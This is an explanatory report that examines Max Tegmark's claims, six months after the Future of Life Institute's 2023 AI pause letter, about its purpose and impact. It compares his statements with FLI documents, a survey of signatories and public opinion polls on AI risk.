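# Max Tegmark's verdict on the AI pause letter, six months on

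## What did Tegmark say six months after the pause letter?

The pause letter is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, dated 22 March. In it, FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. If the labs did not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

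FLI is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its stated mission includes avoiding existential risks, meaning risks that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Max Tegmark, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and author of the book *Life 3.0*, co-founded FLI and was its president when the letter came out. Its executive director was Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

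Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several AI nonprofits and outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

The letter had over 1,100 signatures by 29 March, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. A copy the Future of Life Institute (FLI) produced on 5 May gives 27,565, and by September the total had passed 30,000. The early list was not entirely reliable, because the letter leaked onto social media before its planned release and pranksters added names. FLI said within days that it had improved its checks and that the names at the top were genuine.

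The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* concedes that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Hurst notes in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* that Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic unveiled Claude 2 during those months. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter and was an adviser to the institute, started his own AI company.

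### The Guardian interview

On 21 September 2023, a day before the six months ran out, the Guardian published an interview with Tegmark by its reporter Dan Milmo. Milmo quotes some of Tegmark's claims directly and summarizes others.

Milmo's summary, in his own words, is that Tegmark had not expected the letter to stop the companies because competition was so intense. Tegmark's quoted words begin with his explanation that corporate leaders had told him privately they wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom". In such a race, each company becomes less careful because it would fall behind if it were careful alone. On this account, the labs' refusal to pause is weak evidence of what their leaders believed, since they would have carried on whether or not they feared the technology.

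It is a neat explanation, and an outsider cannot easily check it, because the evidence is what executives said to Tegmark in private.

Six months after the letter, Tegmark called it a success and said it had had more impact than he expected. He said there had been "pent-up anxiety" about the pace of AI, which people had kept to themselves for fear of looking like scaremongers, and that the letter "made it socially acceptable" to talk about it. This is a claim about what people felt able to say, which is narrower than a claim about what they believed, but retellings have blurred the two. For example, The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*, a report on the Guardian interview, describes him as insisting that the letter led to mainstream acceptance of AI's potential dangers.

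Tegmark still wanted a pause. He told the Guardian that developers should not build models more powerful than existing ones until the new models could meet agreed safety standards, and added, "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause." In March, FLI's letter had asked the labs to stop first and use the six months to write shared safety protocols. By September, Tegmark was putting the standards first, and a company would have to pause until it could show that its next model met them. He also wanted strict control of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and compared sharing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons.

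### Semafor and MIT Technology Review

Milmo paraphrased Tegmark's point about expectations, so the best source for it is an edited interview that the news site Semafor published the next day, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). Asked what effect the letter had had, given that there had obviously been no pause, Tegmark replied, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause."

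That sentence covers a pause by anybody, including governments, while the Guardian's version is only about companies. But it is also narrower than the Guardian's version, because it rules out only an "immediate" pause. Tegmark left open the possibility of a later one, and he closed the interview by predicting that if politicians listened to voters rather than lobbyists, there would be safety standards, which would "cause there to be a pause".

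Tegmark said, "My key goal with the pause letter was to legitimize this", meaning the anxiety that people had been afraid to express. He wanted them to feel safe discussing whether to continue at full speed or slow some things down. In the introduction, Albergotti promises an account of Tegmark's "real goal", which hints at a hidden motive that Tegmark's own word, "key", does not suggest.

As evidence of success, Tegmark said that since March the Senate had held hearings, politicians had become comfortable asking questions about AI, and people from far outside the field had been saying that "tech bros" should not decide the future. He called himself "overwhelmed" by this. Mark Brakel, Tegmark's colleague and FLI's director of policy, similarly told Hurst that the institute had not expected the response, which included a Senate hearing that cited the letter and a formal reply from the European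 Parliament.

Tegmark still wanted to slow AI down, and most of the Semafor interview is about how to do it. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does not let a company sell a medicine until it has convinced experts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Albergotti objected that by the time anyone can test a dangerous AI, somebody has already built it. Tegmark cited biosafety labs, where governments regulate the research as well as the product. When Albergotti pointed out that labs leak anyway, Tegmark took that as a reason for stricter rules. He also wanted sellers of AI chips to know who their big buyers were, and developers to be liable for harm.

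He also saw the matter as urgent. He cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, would arrive in 2026. He said that company leaders and researchers he spoke to had shortened their own estimates from decades to a year or two, but that he did not know himself when AGI would arrive.

The third interview appeared in MIT Technology Review, and AIPressRoom reposted it as *Six months on from the "pause" letter*. In it, Tegmark said, "The key goal of the letter was to mainstream the conversation". He wanted to move the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme. The idea is that an opinion can be common in private and still lie outside the window, and that a public act by respected people can bring it inside without changing anybody's mind. According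 to the interviewer's paraphrase, the people who had kept silent were AI researchers and technology executives who had told Tegmark they were anxious about existential risk. In Semafor he spoke only of "people". The difference affects how the claim can be tested, because a survey of the general public cannot show what executives were afraid to say.

"Six months later, it's clear that part was a success", he went on. But he said that all the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and that the United States had no meaningful regulation. He did not expect Congress to pass a law that year that would rein in the most dangerous work. As in the Guardian, he said that no company could pause alone, because a chief executive who tried would fall behind and be replaced by somebody less cautious. Only governments could make everyone stop together. He explained Musk's new company in the same way,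 saying that Musk wanted a pause but felt he had to keep competing as long as there was none. Much of Tegmark's explanation depends on the claim that the executives meant well, but he gave thin support for it. When the interviewer asked how he knew, he said that he had known them for years and could "sense it" in private conversation.

A short summary of these interviews now circulating wrongly claims both that the signatories never expected a pause and that the letter was only meant to change the conversation.

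Tegmark was speaking for himself when he said "I was never expecting". He did not say in any of the three interviews what the other signatories had expected. He was poorly placed to do so, since there were more than 30,000 of them and nearly all had first seen the letter as a finished text. Musk said something similar in June 2023, also speaking only for himself.

Tegmark also did not say that changing the conversation was the only aim. The phrases "key goal" and "that part was a success" imply that there were others. The short version seems to treat not expecting a pause as not wanting one. A union may open with a wage demand that it does not expect the employer to meet, and still want the money.

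A better reason to be careful with Tegmark's account is its timing. He gave all three interviews when he already knew that no lab had paused, and the organiser of a failed appeal has an obvious motive for saying that he never expected it to work. The interviews are also not independent evidence, because he used almost the same phrases in each, including the fear of being branded a Luddite scaremonger. His account is consistent and may well be true, but what the organisers wrote in March 2023 is a better guide to what they hoped for at the time.

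### How FLI has described the letter since

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not seem to have adopted Tegmark's account as its official line. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute's own anniversary statement, came out on the same day as the Guardian interview. In it, FLI credits the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", which is close to what Tegmark was telling reporters. But FLI does not call that conversation the letter's main purpose, or say that it had not expected a pause. Aguirre's emphasis in the release is close to the opposite. He said the letter "wasn't just a warning" because it had also proposed policies for developing AI safely, and he complained that companies acknowledged the potential need for a pause but would not say when or how one might happen. Tegmark's own contribution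 to the release is about the coming British summit on AI safety and does not mention the letter's purpose.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, made the statement closest to Tegmark's. Tallinn said he had supported the letter to let the world know about the "growing fears" among AI experts and to see how people responded. A letter can do both without stopping any training runs. Another signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, was much less satisfied and saw a lot of talk, many photo opportunities and no new laws.

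Aguirre continued to focus on the pause in his other writing that month. His opinion article *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial than ever*, which The Hill published, presents the letter as a call to slow development and argues that the US government should at least be able to trigger a pause. At present, he wrote, "the brake pedal does not even exist". In an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he called the British summit the best bet for "slowing down" AI, which Axios described as a "subtle reframing" of the original six-month goal. That is fair, but slowing down is still much closer to pausing than starting a conversation is.

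By the first anniversary, FLI still described the letter differently from Tegmark. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the letter had "called for a pause", that it represented a rapidly growing concern, and that the companies had not paused but had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act, but he considered them insufficient and called the letter's measures "more urgent than ever". He did not mention making fear respectable as a goal. The two men's accounts are compatible, because one can want a pause, doubt that it will happen, and still value the debate that calling for it starts. But Tegmark's ranking of those aims, with the conversation first, does not appear in FLI's formal statements.

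The Future of Life Institute later demanded more than the pause letter had. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute now lists with more than 134,000 signatures, called for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human ability. The prohibition would have no fixed term and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it.

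Tegmark's view of how a halt would come about has barely changed. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he argued again that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before releasing a product, as restaurants and drug makers do, and said this would turn the current race into a "race to the top". He now also wanted an outright ban on letting an AI system improve itself without human involvement. More than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI firms had just asked the US government to back work on ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. Tegmark paraphrased their request as "maybe we should at least build some brakes".

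## Did the letter's organisers and signatories expect a pause?

Most of the signatories who have explained why they signed did not expect a pause. It is less clear what the organisers expected. Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he was "never expecting" an immediate pause, but he does not seem to have made any public forecast before then. In the spring, FLI wrote about its hopes rather than its expectations.

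### The text of the letter

The pause letter gives no sign that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) meant its demand as a symbol. FLI called on all labs, in the first line and again further down, to "immediately pause" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the "key actors". These conditions suggest somebody had considered that a lab might announce a pause and carry on training in secret, and that a lab that stopped alone would lose ground. But FLI did not explain in the letter who would verify the pause, or how anyone would measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4.

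The drafters proposed a government moratorium as a fallback, so they had at least considered that the labs might refuse to pause, though they set no deadline and named no government.

Much of the letter is about how to use the pause. Labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. That is a lot of work for six months, though FLI asked for a pause of "at least" that long.

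Part of the letter responds to OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. FLI quoted the passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now." FLI was probably trying either to persuade OpenAI or to embarrass it publicly.

At the end of the letter, FLI pointed out that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and wrote, "We can do so here". Its examples, in a footnote, include human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

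All this shows that FLI was asking for a real pause, but not that it expected to get one. A doctor can sincerely tell a patient to give up smoking while privately thinking there is only a one in ten chance that the patient will. The letter's earnest wording therefore cannot refute Tegmark's later claim about his expectations.

The letter's closing line gives a little evidence of what signatories expected, because "We can do so here" is a claim that a pause is possible. Somebody who gave a pause a one-in-ten chance could sign that honestly, but somebody who thought it impossible could not. So Tegmark's September statement fits the letter if he meant that a pause was unlikely, but not easily if he meant that it was impossible.

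### What FLI and Tegmark said that spring

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, include the question "What do you expect in 6 months?" FLI's reply first explains how to measure a system's power (by the computation used to train it). It then says that "the central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. Answering a question about expectations with a hope may be evasion or just loose drafting. Either way, FLI did not say that it did not expect the companies to stop, though the question gave it an obvious chance to do so.

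The word "central" fits poorly with Tegmark's later account that his "key goal" was to legitimise people's anxiety. But other parts of the FAQ support him. In the same answer, FLI admitted that the governance measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said that the letter and the proposed pause could "help channel the political will" for them. It said this was already happening, since UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press its member states to move faster on AI ethics. FLI also wrote that the letter had expressed a "huge undercurrent of concern" among the public, leading researchers, business leaders and policymakers.

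That phrase is very close to the "pent-up anxiety" of Tegmark's September interviews, so he did not invent the idea after the pause had failed. However, FLI used it to answer a question about how people had reacted, so it was describing an effect of the letter rather than stating its purpose. The date is also slightly uncertain, because FLI called the FAQ a "live document" that it would keep updating, and some of the wording may be later than 31 March.

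FLI's theory of how a pause could happen was that the leading labs "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. FLI's precedent was the halt that biologists called in the 1970s to experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). That halt led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on safety rules for the work.

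Tegmark made the same argument at greater length in the *Max Tegmark* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 13 April. He described well-meaning executives caught in a race to the bottom, as he would again in September. The letter was meant to put public pressure on the whole sector so that everyone could pause at once. In response to the worry that China would carry on, he argued that the Chinese government had its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

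He also complained on the podcast about how little serious public debate there was, so he did care about the conversation in April. But he mainly described public pressure then as a way to get a pause, whereas by September he was calling the conversation itself the key goal. I would not make too much of the shift, because the two aims are hard to separate in practice when a campaign that works through public pressure needs people to start talking first.

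By 25 April, Tegmark (2023) was writing in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of Google's AI lab DeepMind had agreed to the pause. "No player can pause alone", he added, and he thought the industry had shown that it could not regulate itself. This suggests that he expected little from voluntary restraint. But he was commenting a month after the letter on what had already happened, so his remarks do not show how likely he had thought a pause was in March.

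*Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), FLI's newsletter from the same spring, has a section on the letter's impact. It lists a response from twelve members of the European Parliament, a statement by three international standards bodies, a discussion in a US Senate hearing, and press coverage under the heading "AI safety goes mainstream". The list does not mention whether any lab had slowed down. This omission would make sense if FLI had never counted on a pause, but newsletters for supporters tend to leave out bad news anyway.

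Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom FLI had consulted about the text, came closest to making a forecast among those involved in the drafting. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written soon after he signed the letter, he said he wanted to alert the public to the need to reduce the acceleration of AI development. He asked whether the letter would be enough to convince the technology giants to slow down, and answered that a society-wide discussion was worth starting "even if the hope is slim". He compared the effort to the fight against climate change, which he said should continue despite poor results so far.

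Bengio's explanation is better evidence than anything Tegmark said in September, because Bengio gave it soon after signing and had less to explain away. Like Tegmark, he said that he really wanted a slowdown, expected little from the companies, and thought a public discussion would be worth having regardless. But Bengio was an outside adviser speaking for himself, and he warned that other signatories might not share his answers. His explanation shows that somebody close to the drafting held this view at the time, but it doesn't establish whether Tegmark did.

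### The MIT study of early signatories

The best evidence on the signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two MIT students for a course there. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, and others filled in a written form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

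Struckman and Kupiec found that "almost none" of the signatories they spoke to had signed with considerable hope of a six-month pause. More than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or not even the right step, and nobody had strong confidence that it could happen. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had signed neither expecting nor hoping for a pause, and doubted that any of the signatories "would actually expect a six-month pause". Struckman and Kupiec commented that he "had it right", though their own summary was that "very few", rather than none, had signed because they thought the letter might lead to a pause.

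Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, put the probability of a pause at "probably not high", partly because the companies did not trust each other to stop. The paper's reference list dates his interview to 23 March, the day after the date on the letter. That date is probably a mistake, since the survey ran for about three weeks and all the other dated interviews and written answers fall between 20 April and 8 May.

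All of the contributors thought that AI was developing too fast, and they signed to say so to three audiences, the first of which was the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", much as Tegmark did on the podcast. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down a little, though he granted that this was impossible to know. Perilli thought that trying to influence the developers was hopeless, because people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would not let a group of researchers stop them.

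Others wanted to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will". Perilli was pessimistic about the companies but considered the letter the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators. John Edwards, a retired professor at Aston Business School, doubted that governments understood technology well enough to help.

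The third audience was the public, and here the interviews come closest to Tegmark's later account. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed". But he called this a side effect, which implies that he saw the pause as the main effect. James Koppel, a software researcher whose main worry was existential risk, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take AI risks more seriously.

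These signatories wanted a pause, or more than a pause, even though they lacked confidence that it would happen. Reiner thought that stepping back to give everybody a chance to breathe would be "a particularly wise decision". Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, wanted to slow down so that humanity had more time to prepare, and Koppel did not think that anything more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop.

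Another group did not particularly want what they had signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter because so many technology leaders had publicly agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but that the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, and preferred rules that would let outsiders scrutinise training data and methods.

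The signatories who did not expect a pause felt at least two quite different ways about that. Koppel regretted that a pause was unlikely, while Perilli hardly saw it as a loss. Tegmark shared Koppel's view, telling reporters in September that he still wanted a pause.

Struckman and Kupiec's written form also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that a moratorium was necessary and, separately, that one would happen. The second rating shows what respondents believed in late April or May, not what they had expected when they signed, and "moratorium" could mean a halt by governments as well as a voluntary pause. The paper presents the ratings as charts, and Struckman and Kupiec base their conclusions on the interviews.

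The timing affects the interviews too. FLI had approached hundreds of researchers in the weeks before publication, so most of the interviewees had signed at least a month before anyone asked them about it. By then they could see that no lab had paused. It is easy to remember having doubted something that didn't happen, and more comfortable than admitting to having hoped for it. But several interviewees admitted things that reflected badly on them, such as signing a text they disagreed with or had not finished reading, so I am less inclined to suspect them of making their motives look better.

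The sample is a bigger problem. Three out of four emails brought no contribution, and the people who answered may well differ from those who did not. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged an "exceptionally small sample size" and "unabashed sampling bias". They also concentrated on the earliest of tens of thousands of signatories, mostly experts whom FLI had invited. Someone who signed in April after finding the letter on social media may have had much higher hopes than a professor who had watched the industry for decades. The study is also about signatories, so it is not evidence of what the organisers expected.

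### Musk and Häggström

At the VivaTech technology conference in France on 16 June 2023, Elon Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", but that he had wanted to say "for the record" that he thought there should be one. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported the remarks the next day. This is the clearest case of a signatory saying he had called for a pause without expecting one, and it came three months before Tegmark said much the same. But Musk, too, was speaking after the labs had ignored the letter. He also said nothing about wanting to start a conversation, and putting an opinion on record is a more modest aim than changing what other people feel able to say.

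Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and prominent signatory, later gave an account closer to Tegmark's. According to AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he said that the signatories had not expected an immediate six-month pause, because it was not realistic, and he thought that it would not have been enough either. "This is just something that we put on the table for concreteness", he explained, to get the discussion going. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had said in March that the letter was probably a "conversation starter".

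Although Häggström uses "we", he was in no better position than Perilli to say what thousands of other signatories had expected, or why FLI had chosen to demand a six-month pause. He could explain why he himself had signed, but FLI does not name him among the people it consulted about the text.

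## Did the letter make fear of AI socially acceptable?

The letter may well have made it easier for some AI researchers and executives to voice their fears in public. There is much less evidence that it did this for ordinary Americans, because more than half of those polled before it came out said they were worried.

Tegmark described what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because each believes that few others share it. For example, when a lecturer asks whether anybody is lost and nobody raises a hand, each confused student concludes that everybody else has understood.

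According to Tegmark, fear of ridicule kept people who were worried about AI quiet, and their silence made each of them think the worry was unusual. Then FLI published a letter signed by many respected people. In his view, readers learned from it that people who understood the technology were worried too, so they could now say the same at little risk, and each person who spoke made it easier for the next.

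If the letter released anxiety that people already had, surveys from before March 2023 should show plenty of worry. After March, what people said in public should have changed much more than what they believed.

### Worry before the letter

The first prediction holds up well. The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) telephoned 805 US adults between 26 and 30 January 2023 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". A quarter were very worried and another 30% were somewhat worried. When Monmouth asked 1,005 people the same question in April 2015, 44% were very or somewhat worried.

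The poll respondents admitted their worry to a stranger on the telephone, which is some evidence against the idea that they were afraid to speak, though telling a pollster is safer than telling colleagues.

People do not seem to have been very worried about AI. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group updated until January 2024, includes a Public First survey of 2,052 people dated 19 March 2023. Respondents ranked AI sixth out of seven dangers over the next 50 years for worry, and last as a threat to civilization. The median respondent put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a century at 1%. Earlier polls conflict. In 2017, half of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, but a year later respondents to a survey by the research centre GovAI ranked it near the bottom of 15 global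 risks. People seem to agree that AI is a grave threat when a pollster suggests it, but to rank it low when they compare it with other dangers.

The evidence on researchers is better. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied between June and August 2022. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", while 48% gave it at least 10% and a quarter gave it zero. The median was the same in 2016, but the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority had risen from 49% to 69% by 2022.

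AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% that AI advances would cause it in any way, and 10% that it would happen because humans could not control AI. The second figure should be lower, since it covers only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Different random groups answered the two questions, so the inconsistency may be noise, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact numbers. Only 17% of those contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

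Tegmark's story fits researchers better than the public, because researchers had professional reputations to lose. However, AI Impacts had published its survey results seven months before the letter, so anybody in the field could have known that the worry was common. Perhaps an anonymous percentage reassures researchers less than a list of names, since a young researcher can't learn from it whether her own head of department would laugh at her.

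None of these surveys asked people what they thought others believed, so we can't distinguish pluralistic ignorance, where people wrongly assume that others don't share their view, from ordinary reticence. If a researcher's colleagues really did think the idea was silly, she was right about them, and the letter would have had to change their minds.

### What changed afterwards

The second prediction is harder to test, because pollsters rarely repeat a question word for word. In March 2023, 33% of Public First's respondents wanted AI development to slow down. In July, 72% did in a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for caution about AI. Different answer options may explain some of the increase. Public First offered the option of continuing at about the same pace, which 39% chose, while only 16% of respondents in AIPI's poll chose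 neither faster nor slower.

The most useful polls are therefore the few that repeated a question. Most of the polls below come from AI Impacts' list. AI Impacts warns that the research groups Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have their own agendas.

| Question | Up to March 2023 | From April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August |
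| AI text generation is bad for society (YouGov) | 36% in January | 34% in May |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI (Data for Progress) | 62% in March | 62% in September |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov) | not asked | 57% in April, 56% in June, 58% in August |
| Worry at least "a fair amount" about AI's negative effects (Rethink Priorities) | not asked | 29% in April, 32% in June |

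Results barely changed in four of the five surveys. The exception was the largest, Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), which covered 11,201 adults between 31 July and 6 August and found that concern had risen 14 points in eight months. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that this was "a notable shift in public opinion".

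Pew's result does not fit Tegmark's mechanism very well. Its respondents answered online, without an interviewer to embarrass them, so the 14-point jump looks like a change in what people felt and not just in what they would admit. If the letter caused the jump, it changed minds, which is more than Tegmark claimed. Pew's question was also about AI in daily life, and people can be more concerned than excited about that without thinking about extinction.

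Polls about extinction show no clear trend. In early April, just after the letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. That is lower than Monmouth's 55% in January, though YouGov's question was more drastic. In May, 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI threatened humanity's future, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. The polls also differed on which age groups were most concerned. Monmouth found the most concern among people over 55 and the least among those under 35, but in a second YouGov poll in April, of 1,000 citizens, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

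The fear also did not become a political priority. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) notes that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important issue.

### Tegmark's "two-thirds"

Tegmark also told Albergotti that the polls had changed since the letter, and that one from "just the other day" showed two-thirds of Americans wanting "some kind of pause". He did not name the poll, but the most likely candidate is a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute released it three days before the interview, in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. In one headline result, 67% thought the power of AI models should be restricted. 80 Level's *Most of Surveyed Americans Do Not Want Super Intelligent AI* gives another result, that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent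 superintelligence, while 16% disagreed.

If that is the poll, Tegmark overstated its result, because someone can want a limit on how powerful AI becomes without wanting anyone to stop work now. AIPI had asked in July about a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, and 49% were in favour and 25% against. In August, 58% supported a six-month pause in a YouGov poll. Supporters of a pause clearly outnumbered opponents, but they were closer to half of Americans than two-thirds.

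In YouGov's large poll from early April, the one that best matches Tegmark's words, 69% supported a six-month pause. But before answering, respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had just called for one. AI Impacts lists no poll about such a pause from before the letter, so nobody can say whether support had grown.

### The CAIS statement

What people were willing to sign is a better test of whether they felt free to speak openly than what they told pollsters. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives had signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of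 Anthropic and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that "many people privately would express concerns about these things". This is the best support for Tegmark's account from outside FLI, since Hendrycks also described people who worried privately but stayed silent in public.

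But two months after the letter, Hendrycks also said there was still a "very common misconception", even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such fears. If the letter had ended the field's pluralistic ignorance, the misconception should have been fading by then.

Fear of ridicule may not be why the new signatories did not sign the pause letter in March, either. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, recalls that Altman had criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. Hinton had avoided criticising any company while he worked at Google. Meyer suspects that executives liked the new statement because it did not require them to do anything. An executive who would sign a sentence about extinction but not a call to stop training may simply have objected to stopping. The pause letter could still have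 helped by showing that a public warning would be taken seriously, but neither Hendrycks nor the executives said so in these reports.

### Political effects

Tegmark's other evidence was political, and there he and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly relied on the order of events. FLI wrote in its anniversary release that "since then" the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. Stuart Russell, a signatory, compared governments to people who had finally come back to the office and read an email from approaching aliens. The government actions did come after the letter, but to show that the letter caused any of them, one would want at least a document or speaker that cites it.

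The letter moved some legislators to act. The best example is the open letter that twelve members of the European Parliament published in reply to FLI in April 2023. They accepted FLI's core message, that powerful AI needed serious political attention, but rejected some of its more alarmist statements. They also asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit. But several of them were already working on the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and their reply does not show that FLI's letter changed the law.

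The link to the US Senate is weaker. At the hearing on 16 May 2023, senators asked the witnesses about a six-month pause, and Altman answered that the letter's framing was wrong. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, also testified. This shows that the senators knew of the letter, but not that they met because of it. Their chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the session with a recording of a software imitation of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT seems at least as likely a reason for the hearing.

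The British government announced its AI safety summit in June, about a week after the CAIS statement. In its September newsletter, the Future of Life Institute took some credit for the decision to invite China but did not claim that the letter had led to the summit. The institute also welcomed a speech that month in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the CAIS statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

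### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Hinton

The letter was one of several plausible causes of public fear. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter. At the start of May, news broke that Hinton had left Google, and he began to warn about AI in interviews. The CAIS statement followed at the end of the month. Pew asked its question in December 2022 and again in August 2023, so any or all of these events could have produced the 14-point rise.

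GPT-4 also makes the letter's effect hard to isolate, because it alarmed many people directly and was the reason FLI wrote the letter when it did. Fear of AI would therefore have risen around that time even if nobody had read the letter.

Comparing opinion before and after the letter cannot separate its effect from ChatGPT's, however large the samples, because there is almost no comparison group that ChatGPT reached and the letter did not. Researchers have to choose which event to build their study around. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena surveyed Americans in 2021 and 2023, and Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) presents the launch of ChatGPT as the most notable development between the two surveys.

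There are some hints that AI products, rather than the letter, raised concern. Pew Research Center found that concern had risen alongside awareness, with the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI up seven points to 33%. In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, against 37% of those who never used them. But young people were also more concerned, and if they were the heavier users, age could explain the gap. Monmouth had also found in January that people who followed AI news closely were no more worried about human existence than people who did not.

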